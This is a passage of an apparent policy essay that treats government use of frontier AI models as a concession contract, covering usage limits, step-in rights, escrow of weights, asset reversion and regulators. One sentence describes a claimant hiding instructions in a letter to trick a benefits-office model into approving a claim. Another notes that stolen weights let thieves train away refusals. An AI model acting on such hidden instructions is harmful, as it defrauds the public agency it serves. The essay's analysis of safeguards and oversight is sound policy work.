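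Several of Tillipman's objections apply more to secret deals between two parties than to contracts as such. Many governments publish their concession contracts and award them under a statute that sets minimum terms. The published terms of an AI concession could limit surveillance and apply to every bidder, so that no provider could win by dropping the limits.

The government writes the tender, so it could also refuse to include rules that protect people from the government. Those protections therefore cannot depend entirely on what it agrees to buy.

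Critics also object to leaving the decision with the companies. Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law* calls this "reverse regulation", in which private firms set the terms on which public institutions may use a critical technology, though it accepts that such restrictions are legal and common. The objection is fair, since nobody elected Anthropic to decide how the United States may conduct surveillance. But until a legislature decides, removing the company's limit leaves the decision to the agency that wants to conduct the surveillance.

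### A strict duty to serve can remove a safeguard

The innkeeper's duty protected weak customers from a business with local power, but a frontier AI provider's customer may be a state with an army. The state would also be the grantor, so it would both receive the service and enforce the duty to provide it. If that duty covered every lawful use, a provider that refused to help with lawful mass surveillance would be in breach, and the grantor could deduct payments or terminate the contract. The provider's refusal is sometimes the only safeguard for people outside the contract.

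Without a duty to serve, a ministry could lose a service it depends on over a disagreement about one task. Joel Thayer, who filed a brief supporting the Pentagon, makes the strongest version of the government's argument. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026), he accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a vendor that "reserves control over lawful military uses of its technology". The D.C. Circuit's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during operations, quoted in Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

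A concession could separate the two problems by imposing a strict duty of continuity while letting the provider refuse a short list of uses. The parties would agree on the list before signing, and the provider could not add to it during the contract without notice. The equality principle would require the same limits for comparable customers, so a provider could not restrict a ministry merely because it disliked the minister. A refusal would stop only the disputed task. A provider that wanted to leave would have to give notice and help the customer move to another supplier, as Amodei repeatedly offered to do for the Pentagon.

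Under this arrangement, the provider would give up the right to immediately refuse a use that is not on the list. If the government found a lawful but repugnant use that nobody had listed, the provider would have to keep serving until the notice period ended. With six months' notice, that use could continue for six months. A longer list would reduce this risk but give the government less reason to sign.

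### Who could decide a disputed use

Courts are too slow to settle most disputes over a use. Lin ruled 171 days after Anthropic sued, and the D.C. Circuit took 200 days on an expedited schedule. Both courts were deciding whether the government could punish the company, a question that can wait longer than whether a particular task may go ahead.

The provider could decide within minutes whether to allow a use. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders suggested in December 2025 that the Pentagon could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its limits. Michael treated this as a demand for a veto over operations, although Lin noted that it was an offer to relax the limits. No military is likely to agree to phone a supplier during a battle. Government lawyers could decide just as fast, but they would be judging their own side's plans.

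Disputes over surveillance could go to a judge with security clearance. The US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already rules on secret surveillance requests, and in an emergency the attorney general may approve surveillance first and apply to the court within seven days. Under an AI contract, a senior official could similarly certify the disputed use in writing, the work would go ahead, and the judge would confirm or stop it within a week. Congress would have to give the court new powers, because it currently rules on the government's surveillance requests and not on disputes with suppliers.

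Autonomous weapons leave more time to review a provider's refusal, since a military decides to build or field one months before anybody uses it. An independent panel of engineers could test whether the model is reliable enough for the planned role. The panel could follow the timetable in British construction law, where an adjudicator normally decides a dispute within 28 days and both sides must comply with the decision until a court or arbitrator rules otherwise. If the panel agreed with the government that the model was reliable enough, a limit based only on reliability would end.

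Either process needs evidence of what the model did. Claude Gov includes a monitor that gives each request a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores and the monitor cannot block anything. A cleared inspector could read them without revealing military plans to the company. Somebody would have to check the scores, however, because neither a judge nor a panel can rule on a use that nobody has reported.

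## Step-in rights: running the service when the provider fails

If a provider refuses one task, the rest of the service keeps running, but if it goes bankrupt or withdraws its model, someone else has to keep the service going. Concession contracts provide for this through step-in rights, which let another party take over the concessionaire's work for a limited time while the contract stays in force. The public authority can hold these rights to protect the public, and the concessionaire's lenders can hold them to protect their loans.

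### How a public authority steps in

The World Bank's *Guidance on PPP Contractual Provisions* (2019) includes a model clause covering the whole step-in process. The authority may step in when it reasonably believes that there is a serious risk to people, property or the environment, that there is an emergency, or that it must act to meet a statutory duty, such as keeping an essential service running. Dutch and French contracts, by contrast, allow step-in only after the firm has broken the contract.

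Before stepping in, the authority tells the firm in writing what it will do, why, when it will start, how long it expects to stay and how this will affect the firm's own work. In an emergency it can act first and explain afterwards. A firm that has broken the contract normally gets a chance to fix the breach before the authority steps in.

The authority can take over the whole service or only the failing part. The firm must give the authority access and staff and must not obstruct it. The authority has no duty to step in or, if it does, to cure the firm's breach.

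Who pays for a step-in depends on who was at fault. Suppose a government pays a firm £2 million a month to run a hospital building and takes over the heating for a month. This costs the government £300,000 and saves the firm £100,000 in wages. If a government contractor damaged the boilers, the firm would receive its fee less its savings, or £1.9 million. If the firm neglected the boilers, the government could also deduct its own costs and pay £1.6 million. Some French contracts cap what the firm can owe, for example at 15% of the project price, while Dutch contracts add a surcharge.

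The firm is not responsible for the affected work while the authority is doing it. When the firm caused the problem, authorities in Australia and some European countries accept no liability for the firm's losses from the takeover, except for fraud, bad faith or gross negligence in an emergency. Under British contracts, the authority is expected to follow good industry practice when the firm was not at fault.

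A step-in can last from a few hours to several weeks, and sometimes longer. The authority can end it at any time on reasonable notice (at least five business days in the model clause), and the firm then resumes work. If the firm still hasn't fixed its breach, the termination procedure continues from where it stopped.

Step-in works only if someone else can do the provider's job. The World Bank warns that it may not suit an authority that has no operating expertise and cannot find qualified contractors. Most governments would be in that position with a frontier AI model.

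### How lenders step in

Lenders get their step-in right from a direct agreement with the public authority. The authority promises to warn them before it terminates the contract and then to wait for a set period. During that time, the lenders can appoint someone to fix the breach or find a new firm to take over the contract. They usually have to pay what the original firm already owes the authority. They have good reason to step in, because the contract's revenue is often the only money that can repay their loans.

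Lenders rarely use their right to step in. The Global Infrastructure Hub found no case of lenders substituting a new firm in a sample of 250 projects. It does describe an earlier rescue, after the company behind Sydney's Cross City Tunnel became insolvent in 2006. A receiver appointed by the lenders sold the project to new investors, and the sale repaid the loans without extra government money or higher tolls.

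This kind of rescue would not transfer easily to AI. Frontier AI providers raise money as whole companies, so their lenders do not depend on one government contract and have little reason to save it. A bank that had financed a data centre could take over the building and the chips, but it would not get the model.

### Termination, special administration and expropriation

Step-in keeps the contract in force so that the firm can return, whereas termination ends it and the authority then has to find a new operator or do the work itself.

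Special administration is for insolvent companies that provide a service the public cannot do without. A court appoints an administrator, who runs the whole company and must keep the service going until a rescue or sale. An ordinary administrator, by contrast, works mainly for the creditors. England and Wales also let the state take over water, power and rail businesses before they become insolvent, according to the World Bank's *Lender Protections and Government Support in PPPs*.

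Thames Water, which has 16 million customers, may become the first English water company to enter special administration. Armstrong (2026), in *Burnham risks £2bn bill in Thames Water special administration*, reported in July that this could cost taxpayers £2 billion. In September the MPs on the EFRA Committee urged the government, in *Reject Thames Water investors and ensure new regulation prevents repeat* (2026), to reject a rescue offer from the company's creditors, who wanted relief from fines. The committee said the company would run out of money at the end of the year and would probably then enter special administration.

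A government could pass a similar law for AI providers. It would suit cases where a provider runs out of money while its model still works, but it would have little force over a company based abroad.

Expropriation transfers ownership to the state, normally with compensation and no plan to return the business. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* places formal seizure at the far end of a range of controls that also includes custody of models, rights of access to them and authority over their release. Step-in gives the state temporary custody while the firm keeps ownership. A priority order under the Defense Production Act is milder because the company still runs its own business.

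### Two railway takeovers and a prison

British ministers have a legal duty to keep passenger trains running when a private operator fails. They have had to do so twice on the East Coast main line, which links London with northern England and Scotland.

In 2007 National Express, a British transport group, promised the government £1.4 billion for the right to run the trains for seven and a half years. Recession then cut its revenue. The Department for Transport reviewed its accounts every month and by January 2009 thought the operator was at high risk of failure. The department refused to ease the terms, partly because other struggling operators would have asked for the same.

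In July National Express announced that it would not put in more money than it had already committed, and the government set up a public company, Directly Operated Railways, to replace it. The department gave nine days' notice of termination in November, and the new company took over on 13 November without interrupting service.

The National Audit Office's *The InterCity East Coast Passenger Rail Franchise* (2011) put the cost of changing operators, including the eventual return to a private one, at £15 million. National Express had paid £31 million under its performance bond, so the takeover itself cost taxpayers nothing. The government still lost £330 million to £380 million in expected payments up to 2012, which the National Audit Office blamed on the recession. Punctuality fell from 89% to 83.7% in just over a year, though problems with the track and signals caused most of the delays.

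In 2018 the line's next private operator, owned by Stagecoach and Virgin, also earned less than it had forecast. The Department for Transport's *Short-term Intercity East Coast train operator 2018 options report* (2018) compared a public takeover with a short new contract for the same operator and found neither clearly better. A permanent team in the department had already prepared for a takeover. The public operator would take on the business's assets, contracts and 3,200 employees. The department estimated that the transition would cost an extra £8 million and expected to lose up to £32 million in revenue while passengers got used to a new brand.

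The public operator took over on 24 June as London North Eastern Railway, according to Modern Railways' *Transport Committee report blames Stagecoach for franchise failure*.

Both railway cases were strictly terminations, after which a public operator took over. The takeover of Birmingham prison was a true step-in, because the contract with the security company G4S was still in force. The chief inspector of prisons had found the prison in an "appalling state" and sent the government an urgent notification. On 20 August 2018 the Ministry of Justice took over for an initial six months, using powers in both the contract and the Criminal Justice Act 1991. It installed a new governor, brought in 30 experienced officers and cut the prison's capacity by 300 places.

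The ministry extended the step-in in February 2019 and in April agreed with G4S to end the contract, seven years early according to ITV News' *Birmingham prison to remain under public control after Government takeover* (2019). G4S paid £9.9 million towards the extra staff and essential maintenance, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Birmingham prison contract ended* (2019), and its employees at the prison moved to the public prison service in July. Inspectors who returned in May found that the prison had worked hard to reduce violence, but HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *HMP Birmingham* also reports too little progress on work, training and education.

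In all three cases, most employees could keep doing the same jobs for a new employer. The government also knew how to do the work, since it already ran most of the country's prisons and had hired experienced railway managers. The prison building was already there, as were the track and trains, which the failed railway companies had never owned. None of the private operators came back, so each takeover was a transition to a replacement.

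### Four degrees of takeover for an AI model

A government could not count on any of this with a frontier AI provider. How much that matters depends on how much of the service the government wants to take over.

| What the government does | What it needs beforehand | How long this stays useful |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps existing access open | Contracts with the provider and the owner of the machines, and money for computing | Months, if the provider's staff stay |
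| Runs a frozen copy on its own computers | Weights, running software, safeguards, documentation, chips and a trained team with security clearance | About six months for the hardest work, longer for routine tasks |
| Runs and repairs the copy with the provider's staff | All of the above, plus training code, test sets and agreements with cleared engineers | Perhaps a year |
| Trains successors | Nearly everything the provider has, including its researchers, data and far more computing power | Indefinitely if it works, but only months if progress stops |

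The useful lives in the table are rough estimates that depend on how quickly other models improve and how long the government needs to find a replacement. The Pentagon needed about three and a half months to move two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models, and at that pace a complete switch would take a little over five months. The last third is probably the hardest, so a government should plan to keep the service running for about six months.

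The first degree of step-in resembles special administration. The provider's staff keep the service running on the usual machines, and the government pays the costs the provider no longer can. But a cloud company may own the machines and switch them off if the provider stops paying. The government can prevent this with a direct agreement like the one lenders use, in which the cloud company promises to warn the government first and let it pay the bill. Keeping access open helps when a provider is short of money, but not when its staff refuse to work or its home government has banned the service.

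For the second degree, the government needs its own access to the weights, which escrow could provide. In escrow, a neutral third party holds something valuable and releases it only after an agreed event, such as bankruptcy. Companies already use it for the source code of important software. Under an AI contract, the provider would deposit an encrypted copy of each model version the government uses, along with the software that runs it, the safeguards and the instructions.

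One agency might need little computing power. Suppose the benefits office checks a million claims a month and the model writes 5,000 tokens for each. If the model runs only during office hours, about 634,000 seconds a month, it must write around 7,900 tokens a second. If one server can hold the model and write 2,000 tokens a second, the office would need four servers and a few spares. A whole government that relied on AI agents might need thousands of servers, and could hardly buy them in the week its provider failed.

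An escrow agreement also has a legal advantage in the United States. If a bankrupt supplier abandons a contract that licenses intellectual property, bankruptcy law lets the customer keep using what it licensed, though the customer can't make the supplier maintain it. An agency that only sends requests to an online service probably has no such licence.

The Pentagon already had something close to a frozen copy, because Anthropic could not shut down a deployed model. The blacklisting therefore did not have to interrupt the Pentagon's work immediately.

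Under the third degree, the government would also need people who can repair the model, retrain its safeguards and investigate faults, and it would have to give them a reason to stay. Paying 40 engineers $1 million each for six months' work would cost $40 million, or four months of fees on a contract worth $10 million a month. A performance bond could cover this, as one covered the railway takeover in 2009. The engineers would have to agree in advance and already have security clearance, because Anthropic's own vetting for the Pentagon took 18 months.

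### Can a government take over a laboratory?

Training successor models is much harder, because much of what a laboratory knows is in its researchers' heads. The blogger jhallard, who spent a few years on the technical side of a frontier laboratory, argues in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* that laboratories have no reliable recipe for a better model. Experiments sometimes succeed for reasons nobody can explain, and leaders make expensive decisions under time pressure with incomplete evidence. A few specialists can make the difference between a leading laboratory and an average one.

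The government cannot compel those specialists to stay or work hard. Many are already rich, some care more about the company's mission than about money, and California does not enforce noncompete agreements. Meta offered top researchers tens of millions of dollars but had still not caught up with the leading American laboratories when jhallard wrote in early 2026.

In jhallard's thought experiment, a government forces an AI company to remove its model's refusals. The work takes twice as long as usual, and then three or four important researchers leave within a month. Investors lose confidence, and the government has to rescue the company, taking seats on its board in exchange. By the time the government has control, the company has fallen behind its competitors.

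This argument is strong against a forced takeover meant to keep a laboratory at the frontier, but much weaker against a temporary step-in, because a government that needs to keep the service running for six months doesn't have to invent anything. Running a finished model is difficult engineering, but engineers can write down the steps and practise them. Some of that knowledge probably exists outside the laboratories already, since Amazon's cloud offers Anthropic's models in secure government environments.

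For repairs, the objection is somewhere in between. Government engineers could fix a server fault with good documentation, but they might struggle to find out why a model has started giving worse answers. Anthropic needed user complaints to help trace the faults that degraded Claude in 2025.

jhallard also expects the objection to weaken as AI takes over more of the research. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers can fall apart under pressure, but one that depends on 15 executives and automated systems would be easier for a government to control. Nobody knows how far this will go, so a government signing a contract now should not rely on being able to train successors.

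The copy the government can obtain will lose its lead quickly. jhallard estimates that it will fall behind the best closed models within three months and may fall behind what hobbyists can run at home within a year. The best open-weight models are about six months behind the frontier, so by the end of a six-month step-in, a copy that had not been updated would be roughly level with models anyone can download. A model at that level would be good enough for checking benefit claims, but relying on it for cyber defence could be dangerous.

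### Making the right usable

A ministry may hold a well-drafted step-in right but have nobody who can start the model. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) describes a similar gap between formal and practical control. A commander may approve every decision an AI system recommends, but the supplier still shapes those decisions if it controls which requests the model refuses and when the model changes.

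Under one proposal, the military would own the software around the model. This software would choose which model handles each request, check the answers against the military's rules, keep records and require human approval for serious actions. Each model would return its answers in a common format so that the military could replace it without rebuilding the rest. The system would also need a degraded mode, which is a simpler way of working when no suitable model is available.

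Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether the mission can continue if one supplier changes its policy, withdraws its service or fails certification. Their paper argues for a design without testing it, and they keep the details of their own system secret. It therefore offers no evidence of how well the replacement would work in practice. A common format also can't make two models equally good, and prompts and procedures developed for one may work badly with another.

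An agency could test a replacement model by sending 5% of its ordinary work to a second provider all year. A benefits office that handles a million claims a month would process 50,000 of them with the second provider's model, and its staff would discover problems before an emergency. For most civilian work this is better than escrow, because the second provider maintains the replacement model.

Escrow is more useful where no second provider is good enough or where the whole sector might withdraw. An agency that relies on it should practise restoring the service. Twice a year, its team could run the current version from escrow on government machines, process a day's work and compare the results with the live service. If the restored model failed because the provider had left out software, the contract could treat that as a breach and reduce the provider's payment. The department that took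 over the East Coast rail line in 2018 had a permanent team ready, and a government that wants to run an AI model will need one too.

### The risks of holding a copy

Every extra copy of the weights gives thieves another target. Suppose a provider has a 1% chance each year of losing its weights to a thief, and the escrow site is equally secure. An unencrypted copy there would raise the total risk to almost 2%. If the escrow agent encrypted the copy and kept the key at another equally secure site, a thief would need to break into both to steal that copy. The chance would be 1% of 1%, or 0.01%, if the two break-ins were independent. A foreign intelligence service could target both sites together, so the real risk would be higher. The protection also mostly disappears during a step-in, because the computers have to decrypt the weights to run them.

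Someone who steals the weights can train away the model's built-in refusals. A provider could reasonably refuse to deposit a copy of a model with the hacking ability of Claude Mythos 5. For less dangerous models, the escrow agent could hold only the versions that agencies are using and destroy each one after it is retired.

A frozen copy also misses later security fixes. If a government had frozen Claude Fable 5 when it came out in June 2026, its copy would lack the stricter classifier of the July version. The danger is greatest where a model reads material from outsiders. A claimant could hide instructions in a letter to the benefits office and trick the model into approving the claim. Staff could check every approval, but that would use up much of the time the model saves.

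Governments could also misuse the right. If a ministry can obtain the weights whenever a provider fails to perform, it can easily get around the provider's usage restrictions. The contract should therefore state that refusing a use on the agreed list of restricted uses does not trigger step-in, and that the provider's safeguards stay in place while the government runs the model. Someone outside the ministry should also confirm that a trigger has occurred before the escrow agent releases anything. At Birmingham prison, the government stepped in after a warning from an independent inspector.

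Export controls like those of June 2026 could also prevent an American provider or escrow agent from handing over the weights to a foreign government. That government would need to have a copy in its own country before any ban, and it would need the US government's agreement that it could keep using it.

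## Asset reversion: what passes to the state at the end

When a step-in ends, the firm normally gets its business back. Reversion at the end of a concession is permanent.

Governments have two reasons to insist on asset reversion. The service has to continue, and a new operator can't unload ships without quays and cranes. Users or taxpayers have also paid for the assets, because the firm sets its tolls or fees to recover its investment, with a profit, before the contract ends. If the firm kept a port, the public would have to pay for the same quays again under the next contract.

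### Three classes of asset

French law has detailed rules on what passes to the state. lesepl.fr (2024) traces them to an 1898 ruling on the gas company of Castelsarrasin, a town in south-west France. The modern version, in French Business Law's *Article L3132-4 of the French Public procurement code*, sorts a concession's assets into three classes:

- Returned assets (*biens de retour*) are those that the firm paid for and the service needs, such as the pipes of a water network. Unless the contract provides otherwise, they belong to the public authority from the day the firm builds or buys them.
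- Buy-back assets (*biens de reprise*) are useful to the service but not essential. The firm owns them, and the contract may let the authority take them at the end, usually for a price.
- The firm's own assets (*biens propres*) are everything else, and the firm keeps them.

The parties can change only some of this. In a dispute over the electricity network of Douai, in northern France, the Conseil d'État (2012) ruled that a contract may let the firm own some necessary assets during the term if they are not on public land and the authority can block their sale. But once the firm has written off the cost of a necessary asset over its years of use, the contract can't stop the asset from passing to the authority free of charge.

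A worn-out port is worth little, so concession contracts also set the condition in which the firm must return it. The World Bank recommends a survey at least one to two years before the contract ends, and French motorways can be surveyed seven years ahead. The firm must repair whatever falls short. To make sure it does, the government usually pays part of the firm's income into a retention fund during the last few years and releases the money after the repairs.

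A higher standard costs more. If the government wants a heating system handed over with ten years of life left, the firm may have to buy a new boiler near the end of the contract, and it will add the cost to its bid. The World Bank questions whether this is good value when a cheaper technology may exist by then, a doubt that applies even more strongly to AI models.

### Paying for an early end

A government that ends a concession early gets the assets before the firm has recovered their cost. Article L3136-10 of the French public procurement code requires the government to pay the net book value, the part of the cost that the firm has not yet written off. If an asset would outlast the contract, the calculation spreads its cost over the contract term. The parties can agree on a lower payment but not a higher one.

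The World Bank advises against basing termination payments on book value, because doing so can overpay or underpay the firm and probably ignores the asset's physical state. It recommends basing them on how the firm financed the project and who caused the termination.

Suppose a port company still owes its lenders $500 million and its owners have $167 million invested. If the government cancels for its own reasons, it pays both sums plus the profit the owners expected and the cost of ending staff and supplier contracts. If a long war or natural disaster ends the contract, the government pays roughly the same without the lost profit. If the company defaults, the government often repays only the debt. Some contracts deduct 5 to 20% from that, which would leave the lenders with $400 million to $475 million.

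It makes sense to pay a firm something even after it breaks its contract. A government that could take a finished port for nothing would have a reason to look for a breach, and lenders would charge more to cover that risk.

### Panama's canal ports

In 2026 Panama took over two ports without agreeing on any payment. Panama Ports Company, a subsidiary of the Hong Kong conglomerate CK Hutchison, had run Balboa and Cristóbal, at the Pacific and Atlantic entrances to the canal, since 1997. On 29 January Panama's Supreme Court announced that the laws behind the concession were unconstitutional (The Maritime Executive, *Panama Court Finds CK Hutchison's Port Terminal Concession Unconstitutional*, 2026). The ruling also struck down an extension the state had granted in 2021 (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). US officials had been pressing Panama to reduce Chinese influence at the canal, and CK Hutchison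 and the Chinese government suggested that the decision was political.

The ruling became final when the government published it on 23 February. The government immediately occupied both terminals and took control of the equipment. According to the shipping publication Riviera, the government gave 18-month contracts to APM Terminals, owned by the Danish shipping group Maersk, and to TIL, the terminal company of Maersk's rival MSC. They will run the ports until Panama completes a new tender. The government could replace PPC this quickly because cranes and quays work for any competent operator, and two of the world's largest were willing to take over.

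The compensation will take much longer to settle. PPC is seeking $2 billion in arbitration at the International Chamber of Commerce, according to IISD's *Panama Faces USD 2 Billion Claim* (2026). On 20 August CK Hutchison itself started a second case, under an investment treaty, for more than $1.5 billion. In Escala's *Se descarta una doble indemnización a favor de PPC y CK Hutchison* (2026), a Panamanian lawyer points out that both cases concern the same investment, so adding the claims together would probably count some losses twice. Panama was still hiring lawyers for the treaty case in November. That month its Comptroller, the state auditor, filed a criminal complaint against PPC and former maritime officials, according to The Rio Times' *Panama Auditor Files Complaint Over Ports* (2026).

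A compensation clause may not help a firm if a court strikes down the concession that contains it. An AI provider negotiating a concession abroad would therefore want protection outside the contract, such as an investment treaty between its home country and the buyer's.

PPC has also brought a case against Maersk. JURIST's *Hong Kong multinational brings arbitration proceedings against Maersk* quotes PPC's complaint that the new operator at Balboa "has utilized PPC operational facilities and information". Information is a small part of what a new operator takes over in a port, but in an AI service it would be almost everything except the machines.

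### Sorting the parts of an AI service

French courts already apply reversion to some digital assets. The company Culturespaces ran the Roman monuments of Nîmes until 2021, when the city chose another operator. In *Commune de Nîmes* (2022), the Conseil d'État ordered Culturespaces to hand over control of the monuments' social media pages, because the new operator could not quickly rebuild their following. The company also had to return the stage sets for an annual Roman festival. It argued that the service no longer needed them, but the court held that having needed them at some point during the contract was enough.

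The court did not decide who owned the intellectual property in the pages' content. That question would be important for an AI service, because receiving a file does not necessarily give a government the right to use it. A handback clause would have to grant that right too.

The table applies the French classes to a government AI service.

| Part of the service | Likely class | Reason | Likely dispute |
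|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of the general model | Firm keeps | Customers around the world use them and pay for them | The government may argue that the service can't run without them |
| Version adapted for the government | Returns if it can be separated from the general model; otherwise the state may buy a licence | The provider made it for this service alone | Whether handing it over reveals the general model |
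| Government data and outputs | Returns | They come from the government's own work | Whether the government may use the outputs to train a rival's model |
| Test sets | Returns if made for this service | The government needs them to judge the next model | Whether the provider built them from its own general tests |
| Logs | Returns | They are evidence when a citizen challenges a decision | They may reveal how the provider's safeguards work |
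| Documentation | Returns for the government's own set-up; the state may buy the rest | The next operator needs it | Trade secrets |
| Data centre on public land | Building returns; the state may buy the chips | The service needs the building, and another operator can use it | A cloud company may own it and serve other customers there |

French law is less clear about the general weights than the table suggests. In 2018 the Conseil d'État ruled that assets necessary for the service can pass to the state even if the firm owned them before it signed, because by signing it agreed to devote them to the service. A government could use that argument to claim a model that the provider had trained before signing.

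In *Commune de Douai* (2016), however, the Conseil d'État let the electricity company keep offices that served several concessions, even though Douai's service partly depended on them. General weights also serve many customers, but the court relied on special features of French electricity law, including a single national tariff and one company that holds most of the concessions. The provider probably has the better case for keeping its general weights, since one government's fees do not pay for a general model. Still, the contract can't exclude the free return of a necessary asset, so a cautious provider might refuse a French concession unless the legislature exempted general weights.

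A provider could not keep an adapted version from passing to the state by moving it to a sister company. Casino groups used to keep the casino's building in one company and the concession in another. *Théorie des biens de retour* (Castagnino, Régeon and Rivière, 2025) explains that the Conseil d'État ended this in July 2025. Property owned by another company now also returns if that company has close ties to the concessionaire and the property serves only the concession. An independent cloud company that rents machines to the provider would meet neither condition.

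How much of an adapted model the government can get depends on how the provider adapted it. If the provider trained all the weights further on government examples, the result contains the general model. If the provider added a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, it can hand over the adapter alone. But an adapter works only with the model it was trained for, so the examples used to train it are more useful to a new provider. Because the GSA's clause requires the contractor to delete government data from fine-tuned weights, a handback clause would need to require the transfer before the deletion.

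Data is the easiest part to settle. French Business Law's *Article L3131-2* requires a concessionaire to give the authority the data essential to the service in an open, machine-readable format. Model outputs may be harder, because AI providers' standard terms commonly forbid customers to use outputs to train competing models.

### What a port and a model are worth at the end

Firms often write off an asset in equal yearly amounts. If it cost C and has a useful life of T, its book value after time t is

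C × (1 − t/T)

Under straight-line depreciation, a $1 billion port with a useful life of 30 years would still be worth about $667 million at the end of a ten-year contract. A $1 billion model with a useful life of 18 months would lose all its value eight and a half years before the contract ended.

By the end of the contract, the provider would have replaced that model several times. If it released a new $1 billion model every 18 months, the seventh would arrive after nine years. At the end of year 10, that model would be a year old and have a book value of $333 million. Under French law, the state gets a necessary asset free only to the extent that the firm has written it off. A government that claimed the whole model could therefore owe that amount for something with six months of useful life left. By contrast, the port would be fully written off by the end of a 30-year concession and might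 work for decades more.

Book value is also a poor guide to what a model is worth. Goldstein and Salib cite a rate at which the cost of matching a given model halves every eight months. At that rate, matching a $1 billion model would cost about $460 million after nine months, $210 million after 18 and, if the trend held that long, $30,000 after ten years. Book value is close to this replacement cost at nine months but too low at 18, when the model may still be good enough for drafting letters.

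The same decline limits what a government would owe for ending an AI contract early. The World Bank's method would be hard to apply, because no particular loan pays for one government's service. Book value is easier to use, but the parties must first decide how much of the model's cost belongs to the contract. If the government supplies 0.15% of the provider's revenue, its share of the $500 million in book value left after nine months is $750,000. The provider can recover the rest from its other customers.

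A version built for one classified network has no other customers, so the government would owe the entire unrecovered cost of building it. If the version cost $36 million and lasts 18 months, the government would owe $34 million if it ended the contract one month after delivery, and $12 million if it ended it after a year. A government that is thinking of ending the contract should therefore decide before it orders the next version.

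### Why not demand the general weights?

Without the general weights, the service that returns to the government can't answer queries until the government finds another model. The government could therefore make transfer of the weights a condition of the concession.

Few providers would agree to hand over a model. A government paying $10 million a month, or $120 million a year, would be asking the provider to risk a $1 billion model that earns most of its money elsewhere. Other governments would ask for the same terms, and investors would expect to recover less from each new model. Reversion also lacks its usual justification here, because this government's taxpayers have paid for only a small part of the model.

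Each additional escrow copy would also increase the risk of theft. If 20 governments each held a copy with a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year would be about 18%, assuming the thefts were independent. A stolen model could help a criminal break into computer systems even if it had no book value.

The extra danger from handing over a model's weights shrinks as open-weight models reach the same level. Handing over a two-year-old model might therefore add little risk, but by then the government could probably download a better one for free. These objections rule out taking the general weights, but they apply much less to the parts the provider made only for the government.

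### Investment near the end of a term

A firm that must soon give up an asset has little reason to improve it. The World Bank warns that firms near the end of a contract tend to "sweat" their assets by putting off replacements and major maintenance. The firm's lenders will not stop this, because by then it has usually repaid them and they no longer watch it closely.

In AI, this problem affects only part of the service. A provider will keep improving its general model for its other customers, whatever happens to one contract. But it may neglect the adapted version, the government's test sets and the documentation.

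Suppose a new adapted version costs the provider $3 million, lasts 18 months and earns an extra $250,000 a month in fees. It would earn $4.5 million over its full life, so it is worth making. With only ten months left on the contract, it would earn $2.5 million and the provider would not make it. The government could promise to pay the unrecovered cost when the contract ends. With eight of the 18 months remaining, that would be 8/18 of $3 million, or about $1.3 million. The provider would then receive $3.8 million in total and go ahead. The government should approve each such investment first, or the provider could order expensive work in the last months and charge the government for it.

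A retention fund could protect the handback. If the government withheld 10% of a $10 million monthly fee for the last six months of the contract, it would hold $6 million. It could release the money once another provider had run the service for a week using only the data, tests and documents the first provider had handed over.

### What the state could take instead

Test sets and data probably keep their value longest. If an official needs ten minutes to write a reference answer, 2,000 cases take about 333 hours. The government can then use them to judge every later model from any provider, though it would have to replace cases as the law changes. The data can also help a new provider adapt its own model, if the contract overrides any ban on training with the outputs.

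A perpetual licence would let the government keep using an old version of the model after the contract ends. This is most useful where officials have spent months testing and approving a system built on that version and would have to start again if the model changed. For other work, a free open-weight model may soon be better. The government would also need somewhere to run the old version. Giving the government the weights would bring back the security risk, while leaving them with the provider would require it to reserve chips for a model few other customers want.

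A share of revenue would give the government an asset that doesn't become outdated. Suppose a provider used a tax office's records to develop a fraud-detection tool and sold $200 million of it to other countries. A 5% royalty would pay the tax office $10 million. A royalty can work for a separate product with its own sales figures, but it would be very hard to apply to a general model because nobody can tell how much of the model's revenue came from one government's data.

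Letting the firm keep an asset in return for a lower price may be simpler than transferring it to the state. The World Bank accepts this approach where the asset will still be useful to the firm after the contract. But bids often fall very little, because the firm can't predict what a building will be worth in 25 years and ignores the value. An AI provider that keeps its general model can sell it to other customers from the first day, so it has less reason to leave that value out of its bid.

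## Independent regulators: who checks performance and settles disputes

A provider that hands over its data and documents at the end of a contract will want the money in the retention fund. If the contract has only two parties, the ministry decides whether the handover was good enough, and it keeps $6 million if it decides against the provider. The ministry has the same conflict of interest throughout the contract, because it wrote the provider's duties as grantor, wants more service for its money as customer, and judges whether the provider has met those duties.

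Governments sometimes exploit this position. *Concessions of Infrastructure in Latin America* (Guasch, Laffont and Straub, 2006) describes a toll road in Pernambuco, Brazil, where the regional government unilaterally cut the tolls shortly before an election. In Tucumán, Argentina, a new government tried to limit water price rises that its predecessor had agreed to, and the firm abandoned the concession in 1996.

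A firm can also take advantage of a ministry, because it knows much more than the ministry does about its own costs and faults. Courts act only when somebody sues, so many governments give the job of oversight to a regulator that watches the service all the time.

### Five tests of independence

A regulator can depend on the government that created it, on the firm it watches, or on both. Five questions show how far it does:

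1. Who pays for it? Many utility regulators live on a levy that every firm in the sector must pay by law, so no firm can punish them by withholding money.
2. Who appoints its members? Ministers usually do. Fixed, overlapping terms stop one government from choosing them all.
3. Who can dismiss them, and why? The usual rule allows dismissal only for misconduct or incapacity, but governments do not always respect it. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed two members of the Federal Trade Commission, although a 1914 law allowed removal only for cause.
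4. What can it see? A regulator that measures the service itself is in a stronger position than one that reads the firm's reports.
5. What can it order? Some regulators can fine a firm or change its prices, while others can only publish an opinion.

A regulator can do well on the first three questions and still achieve little if it does badly on the last two.

### Statute, contract or expert panel

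A statutory agency, such as an American state utility commission, gets its powers from a law that covers every firm in the sector, whether or not the firm has signed a contract.

Under regulation by contract, the parties write the rules into the concession. Manila's 1997 water concessions created a regulatory office inside the public water authority that granted them. The firms could take the office's decisions to a panel of three arbitrators, which was the independent part of the arrangement.

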